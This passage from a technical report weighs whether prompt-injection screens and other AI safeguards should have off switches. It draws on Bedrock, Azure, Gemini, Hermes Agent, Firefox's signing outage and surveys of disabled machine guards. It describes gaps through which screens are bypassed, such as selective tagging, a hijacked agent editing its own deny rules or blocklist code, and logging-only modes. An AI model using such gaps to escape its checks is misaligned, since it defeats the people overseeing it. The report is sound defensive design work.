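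An off switch that turns the screen back on automatically would protect users who forget to do so, while still letting them choose to turn it off. Suppose someone turns off the email assistant's screen to read one blocked message and forgets to turn it back on for 30 days. At 50 messages a day, 1,500 messages go unscreened. A ten-minute limit would cut that to a few, and releasing only the blocked message would cut it to one.

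The time limit has to work even if the user closes the program. In VS Code, an approval the user gives for one session can still apply after they close the window and resume that session.

A time limit doesn't fix the problem that made the user turn the screen off. Someone whose invoices keep disappearing will turn it off again each time it comes back on. Leaving out the switch would prevent this, but Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection must be acceptable to its users applies to a permanent screen too. People who can't turn off an obstructive screen may paste the text into a tool that doesn't have one.

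### Harm to people who had no choice

The person who turns off the screen may not be the one harmed. If an injected email makes the assistant forward a customer's file to a stranger, the customer bears much of the harm but had no say in the settings. In NVIDIA's example from programming, an attacker who adds a malicious configuration to a shared code repository can affect every developer who copies it.

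A calculation with invented figures shows why the user's own judgement may not be enough. Suppose one email in 10,000 carries an attack, the screen detects 90% of attacks, and one in five attacks that reach the model succeeds. For every 10,000 emails, the screen prevents an average of 0.18 successful attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also blocks about 100 harmless emails. If each wrongly blocked email costs the user $1 in lost time, the screen is worth running when a successful attack would do more than about $560 of damage.

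For a user who bears only a tenth of the damage, the screen is worth its cost only if a successful attack would do more than about $5,600 of damage in total. If the damage falls between those two amounts, the user saves money by switching the screen off, but everyone together loses money.

There is little evidence on how harm is divided between users and others. Zhong and colleagues classified 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, and 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords, which could expose an employer or its customers as well as the user. But they sorted the cases by what the agent damaged or leaked, not by who was harmed.

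The argument also does not apply when the user is the only person at risk. For example, a researcher who tests attacks on a disposable machine with no private data, passwords or network connection has a good reason to switch the screen off, and doing so endangers nobody else.

Within a company, harm to others is a reason to stop employees from turning off the screen, but an administrator could still be allowed to. NVIDIA recommends something similar for files and network connections, with company-wide blocks that individual users can't override. An administrator can weigh the risk to colleagues better than one employee can, but customers and outside correspondents still depend on the administrator's decision.

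### Knowing that the screen is on

Other people can rely on a screen only if they know it is running. Suppose a company lets a supplier's agent read its internal documents on condition that the agent screens all incoming email. If the supplier's staff can turn off the screen at any time, the company can't tell from the agreement alone whether the agent screened a particular email.

The VS Code guide warns that a setting for one agent may not protect another, even within the same product. For example, Claude and Codex can't enforce the controls that a company sets centrally for Copilot. When those controls apply, the editor disables both agents unless an administrator permits them.

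The supplier could keep the switch and prove that the screen was on. Its screening software could produce a signed record of the time, screen version and result for each text, and the company could refuse to continue without a valid record. The company would learn more from these records than from a promise that the screen has no switch, because a screen without a switch can still fail open when it loses its connection, or skip certain fields, as OpenRouter's does.

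Signed records help only people who can check them and who trust the signer. A large customer might be able to do both, but someone who sends the assistant an ordinary email can't. For that person, a screen without an off switch at least removes one way they could lose protection.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people rely on injection screens like this, or whether a guarantee that the screen is on would make them safer. The guarantee could make them less safe if it led them to give up other defences.

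### A rule for deciding

The builder should start by listing every person, program and file that can change the off switch or any other setting with the same effect. If the agent or anyone who might type an attack can change it, the builder should move it out of their reach. If that isn't possible, the builder should leave the switch out and keep the screening program where the agent can't alter it. This applies however accurate the screen is.

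For a switch that only trusted people can reach, the choice depends on who would bear the harm from a successful attack and whether it is reversible:

| Who bears the harm | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person using the switch | Let them have it, with the screen on by default | Let them have it, with a warning and a short time limit |
| Other people too | Give it only to an administrator responsible for those people | Leave it out |

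Whether harm can be reversed depends on the action and on how people prepared. They can restore a deleted file if they kept a backup, but they can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, the harm was easy to reverse in 31%, took substantial effort to reverse in 29%, and included at least some permanent loss in 40%. Those shares probably overstate the usual severity, because people are more likely to report a serious loss than a minor one.

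The more accurate a screen is, the easier it is to justify making it compulsory. In the calculation above, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the break-even damage from about $560 to $56. If a screen often flags harmless text, the builder can still require it to check everything but have it hold flagged messages for review instead of blocking them. If even that costs more than the attacks it prevents would, the screen isn't ready to be compulsory, and the builder should limit what the agent can do until the screen improves.

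An email assistant that can open private files and send messages puts other people at risk of irreversible harm, so its input screen shouldn't have an off switch. If the operator removes both abilities and the assistant only summarises messages for its user, a missed injection usually results in a misleading summary, which the user can check against the original. The user could then have a switch, as long as the software turns the screen back on before the assistant can open files or send messages again.

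## Fixing a safeguard in place while leaving parts adjustable

A safeguard without an off switch can still have settings. In the email assistant, the screen might run on every message while the operator chooses how strict it is and adds rules. How much protection this guarantees depends on who can remove the screen and how far the settings can weaken it.

### Who can switch a safeguard off

From the least fixed safeguard to the most fixed, the person who can switch it off may be:

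1. any caller, meaning any person or program that can send the model a request
2. the operator
3. a central administrator, who sets rules for many operators in one organisation
4. the provider that runs the service, if it approves a customer's application
5. only someone who changes the program's code

Each step gives an impatient user or a hijacked agent less control over whether a blocked text gets through.

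A single product can combine several of these degrees. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and the Gemini API let companies use language models hosted by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can run commands on the user's machine. The table lists their safeguards in roughly the order above.

| Safeguard | Who can switch it off | Fixed | Adjustable | Not covered |
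|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API: optional filters | Any caller | Nothing | On or off, and strictness, for each request | Injections that don't try to bypass safety filters |
| Azure: Prompt Shields (injection screen) | The operator | Nothing | On or off; block or only report | Documents that the developer hasn't tagged |
| Bedrock: organisation-wide guardrail | A central administrator | The guardrail's settings | Extra local guardrails | Regions and models left out of the policy; models used outside Bedrock |
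| Azure: harmful-content filters | Approved customers only | Filtering of at least the most severe content | Strictness | Prompt injection |
| Gemini: core protections | Nobody outside Google | Blocking of severe harms, such as child exploitation | Nothing | Injections that ask for something ordinary |
| Hermes: command blocklist | Someone who changes the code | Refusal of a few catastrophic commands | Extra rules from the user | Incoming text |
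| Hermes: project-file scan | No switch in the main guides | Blocking of project files that match a pattern | Nothing in the main guides | Text from other sources |

### Central and local safeguards in Bedrock

In Bedrock, a guardrail is a named set of filters for prompts and answers. Companies often divide their use of Amazon's cloud among many accounts, for example one per team. Since 3 April 2026, the date of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a central administrator has been able to enforce one guardrail across all of them. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.) The process has four steps:

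1. The administrator creates the guardrail in the organisation's management account and saves a numbered version of it.
2. The administrator writes a policy that names the guardrail, the version and the region, meaning the group of data centres where it applies.
3. The administrator attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.
4. Bedrock applies the guardrail to every model request from those accounts, even if the developer's own request doesn't mention it.

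The numbered version prevents member accounts from changing the filters. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, a policy can't use a draft, which someone could edit after the policy took effect. The administrator can still point the policy at a newer version, but a malformed identifier makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*.

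An account's administrator can enforce a second guardrail, and a developer can name a third in a request. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock then applies all three, and the most restrictive setting takes precedence where they overlap. The central guardrail therefore sets a minimum level of protection that the other two can raise but not reduce.

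Suppose each level can set a threshold for the same classifier, where a lower threshold is stricter. The organisation sets 0.8, the team sets 0.9, and one request sets 0.6. With a floor, the strictest value applies, which is 0.6 for that request and 0.8 for the team's other requests. If the most specific setting replaced the others, the team's other requests would use 0.9, and the organisation's setting would not affect them.

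The floor covers only what the administrator includes. A policy for one region has no effect in another, and if a model is on both the inclusion and exclusion lists, Bedrock excludes it. If the guardrail contains only a word filter, the policy enforces that filter wherever it applies but doesn't add an injection classifier.

Callers can also affect what the guardrail checks, because Bedrock lets them tag the parts of a prompt that need checking. The administrator decides whether those tags count. Under the "comprehensive" setting, the guardrail checks everything. The "selective" setting limits it to the tagged parts, so a caller could tag one harmless sentence and leave a stranger's email unchecked. If a prompt has no tags under "selective", the guardrail still checks the whole conversation, but not the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions).

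AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends the default setting, "comprehensive", for administrators who don't want to rely on callers. The company's January 2026 guide to the preview version told administrators to ignore tags so that member accounts couldn't bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy in the same step honoured them, so anyone who copied it would have allowed the bypass.

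### Settings that replace the level above

Azure also groups its controls into guardrails, but it resolves conflicts between them differently. An operator can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses the model. According to Microsoft, the agent's guardrail then fully replaces the model's. An agent inherits the model's guardrail only if it has none of its own. If the operator turns on injection screening for the model but gives the email assistant a guardrail without it, the assistant has no injection screening.

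A caller can make a similar replacement for a single Azure request by adding a header, a line of extra information, that names a different guardrail. Azure returns an error if that guardrail doesn't exist, so a caller can't invent a weaker one this way. But if an operator leaves a permissive guardrail in place after testing, any caller who knows its name can use it instead of the normal one.

Even a setting called a floor may be overridden at a lower level. Model Armor, the Google screening service described earlier, has "floor settings" that specify minimum requirements for its screening templates. An administrator can set them for an organisation, a folder of projects or one project. Google's *Configure floor settings* states that the lower level takes precedence in a conflict, so a project's settings apply even if its folder has stricter ones. The project's floor settings therefore constrain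 its templates, but not anyone who can change those settings. A buyer who wants a central minimum can test for one by setting a strict value centrally and a loose one locally, then checking which applies.

### Fixed content filters and adjustable injection filters

Azure filters four kinds of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Separate classifiers, called Prompt Shields, detect prompt attacks. The content filters and Prompt Shields differ in who can remove them.

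Any customer can set each content filter to flag material starting at low, medium or high severity, with medium as Microsoft's default. Turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval, so the weakest setting generally available still flags the most severe content. In the current portal, customers can change how strict the controls on user input and model output are, but can't delete them.

Approval may be hard to get. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older portal, allows only "managed customers" to apply for full control and adds that it isn't currently possible to become one. The newer documentation still links to an application form, but allows only managed customers with approval to delete some controls.

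Customers can remove Prompt Shields without asking Microsoft. The older guide states this directly, and the current documentation calls the shields optional and doesn't list them among the controls that customers can't delete. The older guide's introduction says Prompt Shields are on by default, but its table lists the shield for direct attacks as on and the one for indirect attacks as off. Microsoft's current list of default policies agrees with the table, since it includes a check for attacks in user prompts but not in documents. A developer who builds an email assistant with these defaults should therefore assume that nothing screens the emails for injections.

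How easily each safeguard can be switched off can affect which one people give up first. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that the service refused ordinary requests, such as booking a medical appointment. Another user advised starting with the easier step, turning off Prompt Shields, and applying for permission to relax the content filters only if that didn't help. Moving the deployment to another region apparently solved the problem, so the shields may not have caused the refusals. One forum thread can't show how common this approach is.

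Google divides its protections in a similar way. Its *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters for the Gemini API, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Developers set them in each request, and they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The jailbreak filter targets prompts designed to bypass safety filters, so it covers only some injections.

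Other protections in Gemini are not adjustable. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes them as always active and lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. The list depends on the service. For Gemini on Google's cloud platform, the non-configurable response filters target child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

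So both companies fix some harmful-content filters in place but let the customer control the prompt-attack filter. They may regard injection as mainly the customer's risk. An operator shouldn't rely on a fixed content filter to screen for injection.

### Commands and text in Hermes Agent

Hermes has one safeguard for the commands it runs and another for some of the text it reads.

Before running a command, the software compares it with a list of dangerous patterns. If one matches, a second language model by default assesses the risk and approves the command, refuses it or asks the user. Users can turn off this approval step for one session or all sessions. Nous Research's *Security* also describes a shorter blocklist that no setting can override. It covers a few catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole file system. Users who need such a command have to run it outside the agent. The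 same check fails closed when the software can't interpret a command's quotation marks, meaning that it refuses the command.

Users can add their own deny rules, for instance to stop the agent from overwriting a shared code repository. These rules also apply when approvals are off, but the user can edit them at any time with immediate effect. The agent may be able to edit them too, because according to Nous Research its file tools can't read the configuration file that contains them but can still write to it. A hijacked agent that removed a deny rule this way would leave the built-in blocklist intact, because it is in the program's code.

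The command safeguards have gaps. A script that the agent runs can delete files, and those deletions aren't checked against the command patterns. When Hermes runs commands in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, it skips the dangerous-command checks. Nous Research says that the user's deny rules still apply there, but doesn't say whether the built-in blocklist does.

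Hermes also limits how far users can relax one of its network settings. By default, its web tools refuse addresses on private networks. A user who needs the agent to read an internal wiki can allow private addresses, but the tools still refuse the addresses from which cloud servers obtain credentials. The agent's command line has no such check, so the limit applies only to the web tools.

The text safeguard scans context files, which contain standing instructions for the agent and often come with a downloaded project. Nous Research's *Context Files* lists the patterns it looks for, such as attempts to override earlier instructions, hidden web markup and invisible characters. If a project file matches, Hermes doesn't load it and shows a notice instead. Hermes runs the same scan on context files it finds later in subfolders.

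Hermes makes an exception for SOUL.md, the file in which the user describes the agent's personality, but only if the user wrote it. In that case, a match produces a warning and Hermes loads the file anyway, so the user can include security advice that quotes an attack. If the file came from someone else's software package, Hermes blocks it when there is a match.

Neither guide describes a setting that turns the scan off, but one may exist, so an assessor should check the source code or the full list of settings. The guides describe the scan only for context files, not for web pages or email. Nous Research calls the scan's patterns heuristics and advises users to read the context files in any project they didn't write.

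The blocklist can't make up for what the scan misses, because it mainly covers damage to the computer. If a web page causes Hermes to send out a private file, the blocklist may not stop it. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes the deny rules as protection against an agent that makes honest mistakes, and recommends an isolated environment for anyone who needs to contain a hostile one.

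### Mechanisms and parameters

The documentation of OpenParallax, another agent system, distinguishes between a mechanism, which always runs, and its parameters, which the user can tune. *Non-Negotiable Defenses* lists the series of checks on the agent's actions as a mechanism that no setting can disable. The adjustable parameters include whether the policy is permissive or strict, which language model judges the actions, and that model's daily budget.

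Fixing a check in place while leaving its parameters adjustable lets operators adapt it without removing it, but some settings can make it largely ineffective. In Wu and Maslowski's tests, changing only the judge's model reduced detection of email attacks from 95.7% to 17.4%. A small budget can have a similar effect if the system, like Fokou's, continues without the judge once the money runs out.

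The builder should therefore work out how much protection remains when each parameter is set to its weakest permitted value. Suppose a screen detects 75% of test attacks at a threshold of 0.8. If the operator can choose any threshold up to 0.8, the screen will detect at least 75% of similar attacks. If the operator can choose any threshold, no minimum is guaranteed. For the judge, the builder could offer a short list of models that have all passed the same test.

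Some parts should stay adjustable because attacks and ordinary texts change. Operators need to add patterns in the languages their users write in and retrain classifiers on new attacks. These changes are relatively safe when they only add detection, but replacing a classifier can also reduce it. The software should therefore accept a new classifier only if it at least matches the old one's detection rate.

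### Protection that is on only in name

A screen can run all the time without stopping many attacks. The share of all attacks that it blocks is the product of three numbers: the share that arrives through screened sources, the detection rate for those attacks, and the share of detected attacks that the software blocks. The table, again using invented figures, shows how far the result can fall when one of these numbers is low.

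| Configuration | Arrive through screened sources | Detected there | Blocked once flagged | Share of all attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, moderate threshold | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| All sources, very high threshold | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| All sources, logging only | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| User messages only | 20% | 90% | 100% | 18% |

A settings page could show the screen as "on" in all four cases.

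The standard options often include a very high threshold. In Model Armor, the "High" confidence level flags only content that is almost certainly a violation, according to Google's *Model Armor overview*. An operator may choose this level because it causes very few false alarms, but a cautiously worded attack could score below the threshold.

The names of the levels are easy to misread, because "High" sounds like strong protection. Microsoft's current overview reverses the labels. It describes the "Low" setting as flagging content at low severity and above, which makes it the strictest, but labels it "Least restrictive". It labels "High", which flags only the most severe content, "Most restrictive". An operator who relied on these labels to get maximum protection would pick the weakest setting.

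Logging without blocking is useful for seeing what a new rule would flag before it affects anyone. Azure offers this for Prompt Shields on models, where the "annotate" action reports an attack to the application but lets the request continue. Agents built in Azure can only annotate and block. Google Cloud has a similar "Inspect only" setting for Model Armor. The application can act on these reports only if somebody writes the code to do so. Without that code, every attack reaches the model, even if it was detected and logged.

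Unscreened sources are the hardest of the three problems to notice, because the screen works normally on the text it receives. On Azure, the indirect-attack shield for models checks only documents that the developer has marked with special tags, so untagged documents aren't screened for indirect attacks even when the shield is on. In agents, Microsoft can scan documents that arrive as tool results, but only if the operator sets the guardrail to cover tool results. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice lists missing controls for tool calls and responses as one reason harmful content gets through.

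For the email assistant, the builder should fix a maximum threshold, the sources that the screen always checks, and the rule that a flagged message never goes straight to the model. The operator could lower the threshold, add sources, and choose whether to block flagged messages or hold them for review. The builder can keep a logging-only mode for new rules, as long as the old rules continue to block during the trial.

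### When anyone can change the code

No safeguard in open-source software is permanently fixed. Anyone with the source code can delete it and run the modified version, or choose an agent that never had it. Google's core protections are part of a hosted service and run on Google's computers, so customers have no access to the code. But they can still move to another provider.

Leaving out the off switch is still useful in open-source software. An attacker who could get an agent or a tired user to change a setting would have a much harder time getting them to find the right code, edit it, rebuild the program and restart it.

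Most users probably install the standard version and wouldn't modify it to let one blocked email through. Those who do modify it have to repeat the change whenever they install an update, so a temporary change is less likely to remain for years by accident.

A company can go further by controlling which version its employees run. If it distributes a signed copy and blocks all others on its computers, an employee can edit the source code but can't run the edited version at work. In effect, the company's administrator decides who can remove the safeguard, as in Bedrock.

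These benefits are smaller if the agent can change its own program. Python programs can run directly from their source, so editing the file that contains Hermes's blocklist could be enough to disable the list after a restart. Nous Research warns that the agent's command line runs under the same user account as the agent and can overwrite files that the agent's file tools protect. OpenParallax builds its checks into a compiled program, which is harder to alter, but an agent with enough access could replace the whole program. The operator should therefore install the agent under one account and run it under another that cannot modify the installed files.

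## Counting the costs and designing exceptions

A fixed screen also applies to people whose job is to read attacks. Suppose a security analyst has 40 emails that attackers sent to the company's staff, and she asks the email assistant to summarise them. If the screen detects 90% of attacks, it blocks about 36 of the emails. Those emails do contain injections, so they are not false positives, and a screen that detected more attacks would block more of her work. The other four or so go to an assistant that can open private files and send email.

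### What a fixed screen costs

The analyst at least knows why the screen blocked her emails, but other people whose harmless text triggers a filter may not. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Pierre-Yves (2025) described a content filter that blocked a chatbot's instruction to ask French speakers whether they preferred formal or informal address. The filter classed it as sexual material of medium severity. Another user wanted summaries of wartime reporting from Sri Lanka and wrote that the filter flagged half of it for violence. A moderator suggested changing the severity settings and reporting the errors to Microsoft. If the severity settings were also fixed, users could only report the errors, and their text would stay blocked. These are unverified complaints about content filters, so they don't show how often injection screens block harmless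 text.

A screen also adds delay and expense to every input. Suppose 100 employees each receive 50 emails a day, and the company uses the cascade described earlier, with an average delay of 110 milliseconds and 5% of texts going to a judge. At one cent per judgement (an invented price), the judge costs $2.50 a day, and the delays total about nine minutes. A single wrongly blocked email that takes ten minutes to sort out would waste more time. For email, then, blocked work is probably a bigger problem than delay or expense, but screening could be expensive for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day.

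The people who choose the screen may not bear these costs. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS counts calls made under a central policy towards the usage limits of a team's account. The team could therefore reach its limit because of a safeguard it didn't choose and can't remove.

With a fixed screen, users also can't keep a confidential document from an outside company that runs one of the layers. The analyst's samples might name the customers whom the attackers impersonated. The builder can reduce this exposure by requiring the check but letting users choose where it runs, for example by offering a judge that has passed the same tests and runs on their own company's computers.

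A screen that cannot be switched off also makes faults harder to diagnose. If a supplier's email is missing from a summary, the cause could be the mail tool, the model or the screen. An engineer can't turn off the screen and try again, so they need either a record of what each layer decided about that email or a test copy of the system where the screen can be off and all the messages are made up.

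The last drawback is unwarranted confidence. Suppose a company without a screen limits its assistant's permissions so tightly that only 2% of attacks succeed. It then adds a compulsory screen that detects 90% of attacks. Because the company feels safer, it relaxes the permissions, and 20% of the attacks that reach the model now succeed. The attack success rate is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, so the company is paying for a screen and is no safer than before.

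### One policy for many teams

Central enforcement makes it easier to cause a large outage that blocks everyone's work at once. AWS warns that a malformed guardrail identifier makes all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail, so one typing error could stop the email assistant, a customer chatbot, and any Bedrock tool that engineers would have used to find the error.

The identifier must be typed correctly, and the other accounts need permission to use the guardrail. The guardrail also can't include an automated reasoning policy, an optional Bedrock feature, because AWS doesn't support it for enforced guardrails and says it causes failures when requests run.

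In return, the organisation gets what AWS describes as a single control point for a uniform baseline. A team that forgets to set up a guardrail is still covered, and an administrator can add a filter for everyone by changing one policy.

Suppose there are 100 teams, and anyone who configures a screen has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake. If each team configures its own, about five teams will have a faulty screen. If one administrator configures it for all of them, there is a 95% chance that no team has a faulty screen and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five either way, but central enforcement makes failures less likely and means that any failure affects every team.

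People will probably notice a wrong identifier much sooner than a missing guardrail, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for safe defaults. In the meantime, no injection can reach a model through Bedrock. The outage may well be the less harmful failure for an assistant that could leak private files, but it may not be for a service that people need urgently.

AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first, then checking the effective policy (the combined result of all levels) on representative accounts. Administrators should also watch for alerts about invalid policies. If the first stage covers five of the 100 accounts, a wrong identifier stops five teams instead of 100.

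### How Firefox made add-on signing compulsory

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has published detailed accounts of a fixed safeguard that failed for almost everyone who depended on it. The safeguard checks add-ons, small programs that add features to the browser, such as ad blocking.

Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (February 2015) announced that Firefox would soon accept only extensions with Mozilla's digital signature, which shows that Mozilla approved a file and nobody has changed it since. Many extensions were changing people's home pages and search settings without their consent, and others inserted advertisements or malicious scripts into web pages. Mozilla could remotely disable known offenders through a blocklist, but nearly all the offenders came from outside its add-on site, and their developers had learned to avoid the blocklist.

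Mozilla decided that ordinary Firefox releases would have no setting to turn off the extension signing check. *The Case for Extension Signing* explains that unwanted software could change any choice Firefox stored on the user's computer, and the software's maker could then claim that the user had agreed to this somewhere in the licence terms. Mozilla had already documented add-ons that disabled the features meant to inform users about them. With the check built into the program, such software would have to alter Firefox itself, and Mozilla hoped that security products would treat that as malware. The same reasoning applies to an input screen whose settings a hijacked agent can edit.

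Many commenters objected. Some wanted to review an extension's code themselves and take responsibility for it. One had written an extension for monitoring displays on computers that he fully controlled, and said it wasn't feasible to send every version to an outside party for signing. Another suggested keeping the setting in a file that only an administrator could change. Lyon (2015), in *Proposal for cryptographically secure method of opting out from extension signing requirement*, also thought that Mozilla could keep the check optional without relying on a setting that malware could easily change. One commenter asked whether Mozilla would revoke its certificate if someone stole it, and so break every existing add-on.

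Mozilla introduced the check in stages, according to its *Add-ons/Extension Signing*. Firefox 40 to 42 only warned about unsigned extensions. Firefox 43 blocked them by default but had a setting to allow them, and Firefox 48 removed that setting from the ordinary Release and Beta versions.

According to Mozilla's *Add-on signing in Firefox*, the Extended Support Release (ESR), the Developer Edition and Nightly, an early test version, kept the switch. There are also "unbranded" builds, which work like Firefox but lack its name and logo, so that developers can test add-ons without getting every version signed. The switch in ESR lets companies use private add-ons that they don't want to send to Mozilla.

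### The certificate that expired

Mozilla's signatures rely on a chain of certificates, files that link a signing key to its owner and are valid only between two dates. As Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains, Firefox comes with a root certificate. Every few years, Mozilla uses the root to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then uses to sign a separate certificate for each add-on. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared one intermediate certificate.

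That certificate expired early on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so add-ons stopped working for more and more people over the next 24 hours. About 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*.

Nobody had forgotten the date. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, traced the failure to assumptions that separate teams had never compared:

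- The team that ran the signing system knew that the certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored the dates.
- The team responsible for the check in Firefox had switched off date checks for individual add-ons' certificates after an earlier outage. It may not have realised that Firefox still checked the dates of intermediate certificates.
- The testers didn't know that they needed to test an expiring intermediate certificate.

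Mozilla had generated a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it, but the existing add-ons' signatures were tied to the old one. Re-signing them all would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some of them by hand. The engineers instead made a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so Firefox could use it to verify the existing add-ons.

This took a while. Mozilla keeps the root key offline in a secure location, and an engineer had to drive there. The first attempts produced the wrong kind of certificate, and each one took an hour or two to test. The quickest way to install the right one on users' computers was through an add-on, which also had to pass the signature check. The engineers signed it with the new certificate, but they had earlier shut down the signing service to limit the damage and had to work around that too.

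About six hours into the outage, Mooney reports, Mozilla released a temporary fix that delayed the rechecks so that working add-ons would not stop. The new certificate went out within nine hours, and most users received it over the next 6 to 12 hours. The last fix came on 24 May. Mozilla shipped eight versions of the special add-on and six new releases of Firefox in all, according to its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). Some were for older versions of Firefox, and others repaired faults in earlier fixes that the engineers had tested in a hurry.

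The first repair went out through Studies, a system Mozilla normally used for experiments. It didn't reach Firefox on Android, or desktop users who had turned off Studies or telemetry (automatic reports about how people use the browser). Some people turned telemetry on just to get the fix, so Mozilla collected data it didn't want. Mozilla's *What we do when things go wrong* (2019) announced that the company would delete all telemetry and Studies data collected from every user during a week in May. Some people also lost data their add-ons had stored.

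A switch in ordinary Firefox would have let people restore their add-ons within minutes. It would also have let unwanted software turn off the signature check, which is why Mozilla had removed the setting, and some people would probably have left the check off. Mozilla's accounts give no figures for malicious add-ons before and after compulsory signing, so readers can't tell from them whether the protection was worth the outage. Mozilla evidently thought it was, because ordinary releases still have no switch.

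The outage shows that a safeguard without an off switch needs a fast repair route that works even when the safeguard has failed. It doesn't show that a safeguard needs an off switch. Parts of an input screen can also stop working on a fixed date, when a licence key or certificate expires or a supplier retires a hosted model. Mozilla decided to list everything in Firefox that has an expiry date, and to develop a quick way to send fixes without collecting data.

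Advance planning helped with a later expiry but didn't remove the problem. In 2025, Mozilla told users in *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* to update Firefox, because add-ons would stop working in versions older than 128, or 115 for ESR. Five days after the expiry, Mozilla added that a bug was affecting some older extensions even in newer versions. Anyone who couldn't update, perhaps because of an old computer, lost their add-ons when the certificate expired.

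### Whether people work around obstructive safeguards

If people evade a fixed screen, it protects less than its detection rate suggests. The analyst could paste her samples into a chatbot on her own phone, where the company has neither a screen nor a record. Nobody seems to have measured how often people evade injection screens, but German accident insurers have studied a similar problem with factory machines.

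*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examines how often workers disable guards, such as a safety door that stops a machine when someone opens it. Respondents in metalworking estimated that almost 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily out of action. Safety specialists employed in the factories put the share at just under a third.

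This figure is the average opinion of 940 people who filled in a questionnaire, about two thirds of them safety experts, but later publications often present it as a measurement. For example, *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, says the study showed that around 37% of protective devices are defeated. The study's researchers considered a full count but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. They did collect details of 202 cases, but only where an inspector had already found a disabled guard or someone had pointed one out, so those cases can't give a rate either.

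The survey is better evidence of why people disable guards. When the researchers asked for reasons without suggesting any, 43% of the answers were about time, such as working faster or being under pressure to produce more.

A second survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered all industries. In DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, 839 people, most of them safety specialists, estimated that workers disabled guards on 27.2% of machines (17.2% only for particular tasks and 10% permanently). This doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the first survey covered devices and the second covered machines, in a wider range of industries. Some respondents were also recruited through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

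The answers varied with the type of guard:

| Type of guard | Respondents who said workers often or constantly disable it |
|---|---|
| Movable barrier, such as a safety door | 45.4% |
| Fixed barrier, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| No barrier, such as a light beam that stops the machine | 14.9% |

DGUV says the figure for the last type is low because workers usually find these guards less of a hindrance. That fits the idea that people bypass what gets in their way, although light beams may also be harder to disable.

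Asked when workers most often disable guards, 63.3% of respondents chose finding and clearing faults, and about half chose setting up or repairing the machine. These tasks require people to watch the machine move, which the guard prevents. KAN notes that many machines have no safe way to do such work and recommends reducing the incentive to defeat the guard. The analyst has the same difficulty because she needs to see the attacks that the screen is meant to hide.

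Where a supervisor had known about at least one disabled guard, respondents estimated that workers disabled guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where supervisors didn't tolerate the practice. This is only a correlation. Tolerance may encourage the practice, or supervisors may simply be more likely to know about it where it is common.

More respondents thought it would help to make guards harder to disable (53.5%) than to make them easier to use (41.5%). The most popular choice, at 72.4%, was intelligent guards, such as cameras that can distinguish a person from a machine.

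The comparison with input screens is loose. Evading an input screen could be more tempting than disabling a guard, because a worker who disables a guard risks being injured, while someone who evades a screen may mostly endanger other people. But a company can make evasion harder by blocking outside chatbots on its own computers. The surveys support the modest conclusion that a compulsory safeguard should come with a safe way to do the legitimate work it would otherwise prevent.

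### Ways to make exceptions and recover from mistakes

The builder has several remedies to choose from, and each one creates a new risk.

| Remedy | Cost it reduces | New risk | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped exception | Blocked work in one known task | Attackers get text into the exempt area; old exceptions pile up | Limits, reason, approver, expiry date, every use |
| Time-limited emergency access | Outages | Attacks arrive during the gap; attackers cause an outage to open it | Who opened it, start and end, every unscreened text |
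| Approval by a second person | Blocked work in rare cases | Approval without proper reading; delay | Both names, the text, the permitted action, time taken |
| Quarantine instead of rejection | Lost messages | A growing backlog; careless release | Source, layer that flagged it, time held, who released it |
| Appeal | Repeated mistakes by the same rule | Attackers learn what the screen accepts | Rule, outcome, time to a decision |
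| Special build | Difficult testing and fault-finding | People use it for everyday work | Version, user, data and accounts it could reach |
| Staged updates with rollback | Outages and false alarms from new rules | Later protection for some users; old gaps return | Version behind each verdict, every change and its author |

A **scoped exception** should depend on facts that an attacker can't write into a message, such as the analyst's login and the folder that holds the samples. The screen can still score exempt texts without blocking them, so the company has a record of what went through. An expiry date forces someone to reconsider whether the exception is necessary.

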